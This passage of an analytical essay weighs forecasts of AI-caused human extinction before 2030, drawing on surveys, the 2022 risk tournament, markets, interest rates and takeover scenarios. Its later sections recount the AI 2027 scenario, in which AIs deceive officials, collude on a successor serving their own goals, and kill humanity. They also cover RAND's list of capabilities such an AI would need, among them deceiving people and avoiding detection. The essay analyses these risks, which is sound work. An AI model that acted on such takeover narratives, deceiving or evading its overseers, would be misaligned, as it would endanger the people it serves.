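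The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. The median chance of HLMI within ten years was 10%, but the median chance of all occupations being automatable by then was zero. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they raise the possibility that it's because people in the occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of obstacles they overlook when asked about "every task".

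The method of combining answers also matters. AI Impacts averages the probabilities, so a few people with very early dates can raise the early part of the curve a lot. If nine researchers give 1% and a tenth gives 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. Adamczewski merged the task and occupation answers and took medians, which moved the 20% point from 2031 to 2048. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. His more useful finding may be how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of their probabilities for automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

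The 2023 data can support a probability of full automation before 2030 anywhere from almost zero to about one in six. Full automation is a higher bar than automating AI research, since it includes tasks such as wiring a house. A survey question about AI that can research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper was closer to the automation of research. The 50% date for that was 19 years after the survey, around 2042.

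### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. It also questions superforecasters, who have an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what they expected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must:

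- be commercially available;
- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the same post has a different definition, which requires AI to beat the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

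FRI asked about AGI's arrival indirectly, through the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

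"AGI by 2050" therefore overstates how soon the experts expect AGI. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the probability conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057. That date is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions.

FRI published no probability for the years before 2030, but it can't be higher than the overall chance by 2039, which is about 20%. Spreading that 20% evenly from the date of the survey puts a little over 5% before 2030. A lognormal curve through the experts' three dates gives about 1%.

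An earlier result from the same panel is easy to mistake for a pre-2030 forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave 23% for a scenario of "rapid" progress by the end of 2030, but FRI had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match for the world. A panelist could have answered 23% while being certain that the scenario would not happen. FRI corrected its wording after critics, including titotal, pointed this out.

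### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. Its better-known AI question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). One system has to meet all of these conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person.
- It scores at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
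- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. A company therefore cannot qualify by combining four specialised programs.

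The question about the "first general AI system" is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its conditions for a play-money market. Again one unified system must meet all of them:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it.
- It can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when someone gives it suitable robotic hardware.
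- It averages at least 90% on a large multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Meeting either set of conditions would be little evidence that an AI agent is dangerous, because none of the conditions involves running a project for months, choosing experiments or breaking into a computer network. A system could also be very dangerous without meeting either set. A superhuman AI researcher that had never controlled a robot would fail the harder question's model car condition, and an AI could attempt a takeover without convincing anyone that it is human. The model car condition is the most informative because it bears on whether AI could eventually do without human workers, but assembling one model car is much easier than running a chip factory.

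| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, and the July figures come from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions. All of them predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so they can't show whether the report changed the forecasts.

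The median for first general AI barely moved during the first half of 2026, while the AI Futures Project was bringing its dates forward. The median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026. AI was plainly not getting worse, so forecasters on the weakly general AI question are probably predicting, in part, when somebody will run the Turing test and Atari experiment the question requires, which nobody has much reason to do.

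In August 2025, forecasters put the upper quartile for the arrival of weakly general AI at June 2030, which implies just under a 75% chance that it arrives before 2030. The July 2026 median implies only that the chance is above 50%. For the first general AI, the median is October 2032. The three illustrative curves used earlier for a mid-2032 median give it a 12% to 32% chance of arriving before 2030.

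Metaculus has also asked how long it would take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. In February 2025, the median forecast was about 42 months, which would put superintelligence in early 2032 if weakly general AI arrived in August 2028.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so market prices could be a more serious forecast than a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if people expected transformative AI soon. People would have less reason to save whether they expected AI to make them rich or to kill them, so lenders would demand more interest.

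In the standard formula, the real rate is:

r = ρ + γg

Here *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of their spending, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives 21%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to *ρ*, because people value future money less when they might not be alive to spend it.

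Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they argue that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating it.

Low long-term interest rates are weak evidence about whether investors see a modest risk of extinction before 2030. Suppose lenders think there is a 10% chance that everyone dies before 2030 and ignore all other effects of AI. They would need to be repaid about 11% more to compensate. On a three-year loan, that adds roughly 3.5 percentage points of interest a year, which would be hard to miss. On a 30-year loan, it adds about a third of a point a year, which could easily go unnoticed among the other things that move interest rates. Low long-term rates are still decent evidence that investors don't expect an economic transformation at any time in the next few decades.

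*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) strengthens the original argument. In its model, transformative AI moves income from workers to those who control it, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, and even moderate versions of this effect raise interest rates substantially before transformative AI exists.

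The main objection to the growth half of the argument in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) is that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of what people already buy, or new goods. If AI's main benefit will be a cure for a disease, extra spending today can't substitute for it, and people who expect the cure may want to save for it.

The extinction half has a different weakness because people may not behave as the formula assumes. The formula already assumes that someone who fears a 10% chance of death still needs a pension in the other 90% of cases, but real savers may ignore the 10% altogether. Professional investors can't easily correct them, because a bet on extinction never pays out. Interest rates are therefore better evidence that most investors don't expect AI to transform the economy than that those investors are right.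 The rates that Chow and colleagues discuss also date from before 2024, so they can't reflect anything investors learned in 2026.

### Have the forecasters been too slow?

Experts have underestimated measurable progress in AI. In 2023, researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought it would take 27 years for AI to have a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Patel, it took about three. When asked which job would be among the last that machines could do, more of the researchers named one in computing or mathematics than in any other field.

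FRI's panel made a similar mistake. In April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert also gave the 80% horizon an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would double in about seven months during 2026 and then take more than two years to double again. Todd's later estimate of 30 to 40 hours, if it was for 50% success, suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 6 to 10 hours, so the experts' milestone for 2030 may already have passed. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark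 results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The evidence that 2050 is also much too late is weaker. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, with the later group doing very slightly better. Epoch AI points out that somebody can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they measure progress towards HLMI. Erdil thinks along these lines. Faster benchmark progress is not much of a surprise to a forecaster like him, and it removes little of the reason for a late date. People whose late dates came from expecting AI to improve slowly at everything have more reason to reconsider.

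The 50% date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round of AI Impacts' survey, including by 18 years between 2022 and 2024. Good forecasts don't drift this predictably. A fifth round held now would probably give a date before 2042, though nobody can say how much earlier.

### Why these dates are later

| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | About 18% (estimated from the 2023 curve) |
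| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at all desk work | About 1% to 5% (estimated) |
| Metaculus, first general AI | July 2026 | Turing test, model car, knowledge and coding tests | 12% to 32% (estimated) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive work | 35% to 65%, before 2028 |

Definitions explain some of these differences. HLMI requires machines to be better at physical work, which the AI Futures Project's milestones don't. A looser definition can also mean that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, which defined AGI as AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two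 years. These figures are shares of a small group, not probabilities, and 52% of the group thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

But the definition can't explain the gap between FRI's experts and Lifland and colleagues. FRI's AGI requires less skill, because it has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile rather than the field's top experts. It must also be on sale at a reasonable price, and half the panel must agree that it exists. Those conditions might add a few years to the forecast, but hardly two decades.

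The age of the forecasts explains less of their disagreement than it seems to. Lifland's median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, the same month that the AI Impacts respondents, with the same public evidence, gave 2042 for HLMI. FRI's panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some panelists may have changed their forecasts since the report, but the AI Futures Project already expected far earlier dates than the panel that spring.

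Answers also depend on who is asked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers' earlier access to new models could explain the difference, and so could self-selection.

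The remaining disagreement between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project is about whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon master other professions. Someone who gives AGI a few percent chance of arriving before 2030 must think either that no such researcher will arrive in time or that AI will take years longer to master law, medicine and management. FRI's figures do not distinguish between these views, which have different implications for extinction risk. On the second view, a company could by 2028 have an AI that did all its research, and perhaps one that could attempt a takeover, while most of the panel still correctly said that AGI did not exist.

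## Direct estimates of extinction by 2030

Very few forecasters have estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by about 2030. The most careful estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave 0.02%, or one in 5,000, and the median superforecaster gave 0.0001%, or one in a million.

These figures predate ChatGPT and are tiny compared with the public warnings of 2026. If they were low because the forecasters expected powerful AI to arrive late, faster progress since then is a reason to raise them a lot. Faster progress matters much less if the forecasters doubted that powerful AI would kill everyone.

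### The 2022 tournament

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them over four stages. FRI gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, it also rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts, because waiting decades for the outcomes was impractical.

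For the extinction question, respondents estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people. For the catastrophe question, they estimated how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
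| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, citing the full report, gives the first deadline as the end of 2030. A pre-2030 estimate would cover one year less, so its figures would be slightly lower still.

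Both groups thought an early catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Superforecasters considered catastrophe 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but only about six times as likely by 2100. Some teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the two million people who live in the Sahara or the roughly ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Others replied that it could kill everyone without hunting them down, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

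### How precise is one in a million?

Participants might have given low numbers because nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander mostly rejects this explanation, because most of the money rewarded other things. But rewards for accuracy also give people little reason to be careful about such small probabilities. Under the Brier score, a common rule that penalises the squared error, someone who believed 0.02% and wrote 0.0001% would expect to lose about 0.00000004 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

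The superforecasters also disagreed far more than their median suggests. An FRI employee, replying to the same commenter, confirmed that the standard deviation of their 2030 extinction forecasts was 2.6 percentage points. With 88 forecasters, a standard deviation that large requires a mean of at least 0.28%, nearly 3,000 times the median. The mean would be that low if 87 of them answered zero and one answered 24%. The median fairly describes the typical superforecaster but does not reflect the minority who were much more worried.

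The format of the question may also affect the estimates. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, when FRI surveyed the public, people gave extinction a probability about a million times lower if they answered in odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages. An FRI employee suspected that the effect was weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. But even a much weaker effect could be large, so I wouldn't attach any importance to the difference between one in a million and one in 100,000.

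The experts may also be an unrepresentative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Half of the experts dropped out before the end. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met.

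### Late arrival or low risk?

Superforecasters thought AI was less likely to end humanity by 2030 than natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, to which they gave a 0.0004% chance. They thought AI was almost ninety times as likely as those natural causes to end humanity by 2100, so they evidently expected most of the danger from AI to come after 2030.

FRI also asked when advanced AI would arrive, using a definition similar to Metaculus's "first general AI" but with an Atari game in place of the model car. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians of 2046 for AI experts and 2060 for superforecasters, with a 5% chance by 2029 and 2035 respectively. A separate question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The table uses the Bostrom question because it has the same deadlines as the extinction question.

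| | AI experts, by 2030 | AI experts, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2030 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% | 87% | 1% | 74.8% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.02% | 3% | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| Extinction divided by AGI | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Late arrival of AGI accounts for roughly half of the difference between the 2030 and 2100 extinction figures, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it accounted for all of the difference, the last row of the table would be the same for both dates. The experts consider extinction 150 times less likely by 2030 than by 2100 but AGI only about ten times less likely, which leaves a factor of about 15 unexplained. For the superforecasters, extinction is 3,800 times less likely and AGI 75 times less likely, which leaves a factor of about 50. The rest could come from the lag or from a belief that early AGI would be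 too weak to cause extinction.

The conditional risk was also low, reaching only 3.4% for experts and 0.5% for superforecasters by the end of the century (last row).

But nobody in the tournament stated the probabilities in the last row. Dividing a group's median extinction forecast by its median AGI forecast doesn't give the probability that a typical member would assign to extinction given AGI. Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 1%, 10% and 40% chance of arriving, and a 50%, 20% and 1% chance of causing extinction if it does. Their extinction forecasts are then 0.5%, 2% and 0.4%. The median extinction forecast (0.5%) divided by the median AGI forecast (10%) is 5%, but the median of their conditional probabilities is 20%. Another problem is that 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, but only five answered the one about Bostrom.

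FRI asked for a conditional probability directly in a survey after the tournament. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance if AGI arrives by 2070, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. The AI experts' estimates were 6% and 2%, respectively. The conditional question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. Since AGI by 2070 would leave at least three decades for extinction to occur, the 1% estimate is strong evidence that the superforecasters' low figures didn't depend only on AGI arriving late.

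Superforecasters' estimates of when AGI will arrive weren't very stable. They gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, but when FRI asked them directly about AGI by 2070, they gave 13%. The second question used a different definition, AI cheap enough to replace human workers entirely. Still, any calculation that uses their arrival figures could easily change by a factor of two.

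### They underestimated AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

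The experts' AI forecasts look more accurate partly because the experts were more optimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Simply extrapolating the current trend was more accurate than the typical individual in either group.

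This record is a good reason to distrust the arrival forecasts, especially the superforecasters' 1% for AGI by 2030. Suppose we replace both groups' arrival figures with 50% and keep the ratios in the table, despite their faults. With the 2030 ratios, the chance of extinction by 2030 rises to about 0.1% for the experts and 0.005% for the superforecasters. The 2100 ratios would be more appropriate if the lag between arrival and extinction were always short enough, and they give 1.7% and 0.25%. All four figures are well below 10%. With a 50% chance of arrival, reaching 10% would require a 20% chance that extinction follows by 2030 if AGI arrives, and neither group believed the chance was close to that in 2022.

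We can't tell from the benchmark results whether that belief was wrong, because none of the resolved questions tested whether advanced AI would try to kill people or could succeed. FRI also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone who badly underestimated how capable AI would be in 2025 may have underestimated its dangers too, but that has to be argued separately.

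FRI expects to score another group of questions in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. If we survive, we will learn very little from the extinction question, because survival would be only 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of 0.0001% as under a forecast of 10%.

### Why the two sides disagree

Four months of discussion had changed few minds, so in April and May 2023 FRI tried again with people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

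The concerned group and the sceptics forecast the probability of "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which includes extinction and any collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the difference.

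The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. For a concerned participant who put the risk at 25%, a good crux might be an event with a one in five chance of happening that would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress on many other AI capabilities was a weak crux, though people often argue about it.

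Faster AI progress matters little to the groups' disagreement about 2100, because both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant mental work by then. It matters much more for a 2030 deadline. Even the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups also reason differently about unprecedented events. Sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments and start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants start from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more concerned. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although the agents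 involved were not trying to take over.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the original tournament may have ended in deadlock because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This makes the tournament's low figures for 2030 a little more credible, because even the most worried participants were more cautious when the deadline was close.

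### Betting on extinction

Prediction markets have newer figures for near deadlines, but their prices are poor estimates. In March 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%. It was a play-money market with seven traders, and the deaths had to occur within a three-month period. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that most such disasters would kill everyone, so the market could pay out only in the unusual case where AI killed hundreds of millions of people and Manifold kept operating.

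The price of a prediction market on extinction can be too low because a trader who correctly bets on extinction cannot collect the winnings. Someone who thinks extinction is 30% likely has no financial reason to buy at 5%, except to resell if other people become more frightened. The price can also be too high. As *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* points out, a correct bet against extinction pays only at the deadline. Suppose a market on extinction before 2030 stands at 14% in December 2026. A bet against it costs 86 and pays 100 about three years later, a return of 5% a year. Traders who can earn 5% elsewhere have no reason to push the price lower, even if they are certain that extinction won't happen.

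These distortions can leave contradictions uncorrected. A trader on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* noticed that its price was lower than that of a market about extinction from AI alone, apparently with the same deadline. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. In an ordinary market, traders would buy the cheaper bet and sell the more expensive one until the contradiction disappeared, but here they have little reason to buy because a bet on extinction is worthless whether or not humanity survives.

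A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls markets on AI doom "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's play currency). Kendiukhov also created markets that can pay out while everyone is alive, such as one on whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Those prices are easier to trust, but they are estimates of what Yudkowsky will say rather than of the chance of extinction.

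Metaculus forecasters don't have to tie up money in bets, but one of the site's questions is easy to misread. Forecasters estimate when an AI catastrophe will happen, assuming that one does. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports a median between 2035 and 2037, with 2027 to 2030 as the most likely individual years. Because the estimates assume a catastrophe, they don't show that forecasters expected one in those years.

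### Survey figures without a date

The most widely quoted survey figure is a median of 5% from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. It is the estimated probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. Some respondents were asked only about the next hundred years, and their median was also 5%.

Some low answers in such surveys may come from people who have thought little about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts it surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so the result doesn't show that learning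 more would raise anyone's estimate.

The survey's 5% has no date attached, so it is compatible with almost any figure for 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the hundred years after the survey, about 0.3 percentage points would fall before 2030. The tournament's AI experts gave dates, and less than a hundredth of their total risk for the century fell before the first deadline. Dividing the survey's 5% in the same way would give a risk of about 0.03% by 2030.

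## How long extinction would take after superhuman agents exist

Any estimate of extinction before 2030 depends on the lag between the arrival of takeover-capable AI and the last human deaths. Nate Soares thinks an afternoon might be enough. Others think an AI would need human workers for decades, or would choose to keep them. Nobody can measure the lag in advance, so the evidence consists of scenarios, physical limits, and arguments about what such an AI would have reason to do.

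### A scenario with dates

In the race ending of *AI 2027* (2025), OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and its newest system, Agent-5, is superintelligent by December. That December is probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Agent-5 might already be able to seize power openly, but people could still switch it off, so it wins officials' trust with good advice instead.

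In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and few regulations apply. Displaced workers do much of the building, following Agent-5's instructions. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

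In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal. They jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both and supposedly serves both countries but in fact serves the AIs' own goals. By then people know that AI could overpower them, but Consensus-1 waits to attack because more power makes success more certain. By early 2030 the robot economy has run out of room and starts to spread into places where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in a biological attack, and drones kill the survivors.

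Extinction therefore comes 30 months after superintelligence and 39 months after the superhuman coder. At that pace, extinction before 2030 would have required a superhuman coder by the end of September 2026, and would still require superintelligence by the end of June 2027. The deadlines calculated earlier were much later because they assumed only six months between superintelligence and the last deaths.

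Consensus-1 may not have needed to wait until 2030 to attack. In a short summary of *AI 2027*, the AI attacks once it has built enough robots. If the zones make a million robots a month at the start of 2029 and double that rate over the year, they will make about 17 million in 2029. Cotra thought a reasonably sized AI civilisation would need millions of robots. On these figures, a slightly less patient AI could have killed everyone in late 2029, so the date depends partly on how cautious *AI 2027* makes the AI.

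### Could the factories go up that fast?

The robot figures are doubtful. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, and *AI 2027* argues that a robot economy run by superintelligences could double in about a year, or faster while it can still trade with people. It notes that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, that many plants and insects reproduce within weeks, and that countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War.

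These comparisons are better evidence that fast growth is possible than that it would happen by a given date. A car factory doesn't make its own steel or machine tools, so it is far from able to reproduce itself. Insects do reproduce themselves, but nobody knows how long a superintelligence would take to design an industrial equivalent. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots in 2026, reaching a million a month by the end of 2028 would require 1,200 times the average monthly rate of 2026, which means doubling output about every ten weeks for two years. Converted car factories could provide part of that increase, but they would need motors, sensors and batteries from suppliers who had never made them in such numbers.

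Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, has always assumed that machines could surpass the best humans. But in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. In his view, they treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked, and assume that an AI could copy global supply chains overnight and prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. He argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, however clever the planner.

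In *AI 2027*, the construction takes more than two years and starts from existing factories, so "overnight" is an unfair description. Secrecy is also less of a problem than Kaveh suggests, because the factories are in the open and governments approve them. Only the attack has to be secret, and by then people rely on AI to detect threats.

Kaveh's point about materials is harder to answer. A superintelligence could design better mines and ships, but people or machines would still have to build them. He can also rule out extinction before 2030 without showing that the construction is impossible. If everything after superintelligence took twice as long as in the scenario, the deaths would come at the end of 2032.

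Kaveh rejects the comparison with chess, where we can be sure that a much stronger player will win without knowing how. He argues that intelligence doesn't overcome physical obstacles as reliably. Even if the comparison holds, it implies little about timing. A grandmaster will almost certainly beat a beginner, but we can't tell from that whether the game will last twenty moves or sixty. Similarly, the argument that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone can support a high risk of extinction if superhuman agents are built, without showing that extinction would follow soon afterward.

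In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the ending on different grounds. He objects that only one side in the scenario gets superhuman powers. If defenders also had advanced AI, he thinks, a biological attack would be far from certain to kill everyone. A reply, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, points out that in the scenario the defences would also have to come from AI, and the best AIs are all allied against humans, so they could fail to deliver any defence that would stop them.

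That is a good reply as long as the alliance holds. If one capable system stayed loyal to people, or had different aims and exposed the others, its defences might work. The reply also helps answer Kaveh's doubts about secrecy, but not his doubts about hauling material. But physical delays would slow the defenders too, since they would have to manufacture and install their equipment before the attack.

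### RAND's study of how AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

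| Route | What the team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too spread out, even if every warhead exploded |
| Engineered diseases | Unable to rule it out | Communities that isolate themselves would need a separate attack |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would contribute | Enormous industrial production, hidden from international monitoring |

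Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The 2022 tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. To reduce a population of eight billion below that threshold, an attack would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million. The first wave of deaths could be over quickly, but finding the last survivors could take much longer.

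An AI would be even less likely to meet a deadline 37 months away by heating the planet. It would first need a chemical industry big enough to cause the warming and a way to hide the industry's purpose. The Earth would then take years to warm.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's list of what an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
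- the ability to work through key physical systems that computers control;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI that lacked even one of these would fail to cause extinction. An AI could acquire an objective or learn to deceive people during training, inside a data centre. Operating without human maintainers requires physical machines, so that ability would probably take the longest to develop. The team warned that once enough people had died, the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down", leaving nothing to pursue the survivors.

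RAND also considered that several attacks together could succeed even if each would fail alone, and that a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. In the second case, AI would have caused an extinction that happened decades or centuries later.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, disputes RAND's conclusion. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025), objects that RAND gives no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three routes that people have already thought of. A commenter answered that critics should then name another route.

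The reply's other argument is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people out of 9 million, or 0.01% of the population. That death toll understates the force behind the surrender, since a German army had already invaded and could have bombed more cities. An AI would need a comparable threat. Still, the general point is sound, and RAND's figures on how hard it is to kill everyone are of little use for estimating how hard it is to gain control.

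An AI that could take over with few deaths would have no urgent need to kill everyone else, which makes extinction *before 2030* less likely. In the comments, the Observatory adds that there is "no hurry", because an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to do whatever it wanted.

### Reasons for a short lag

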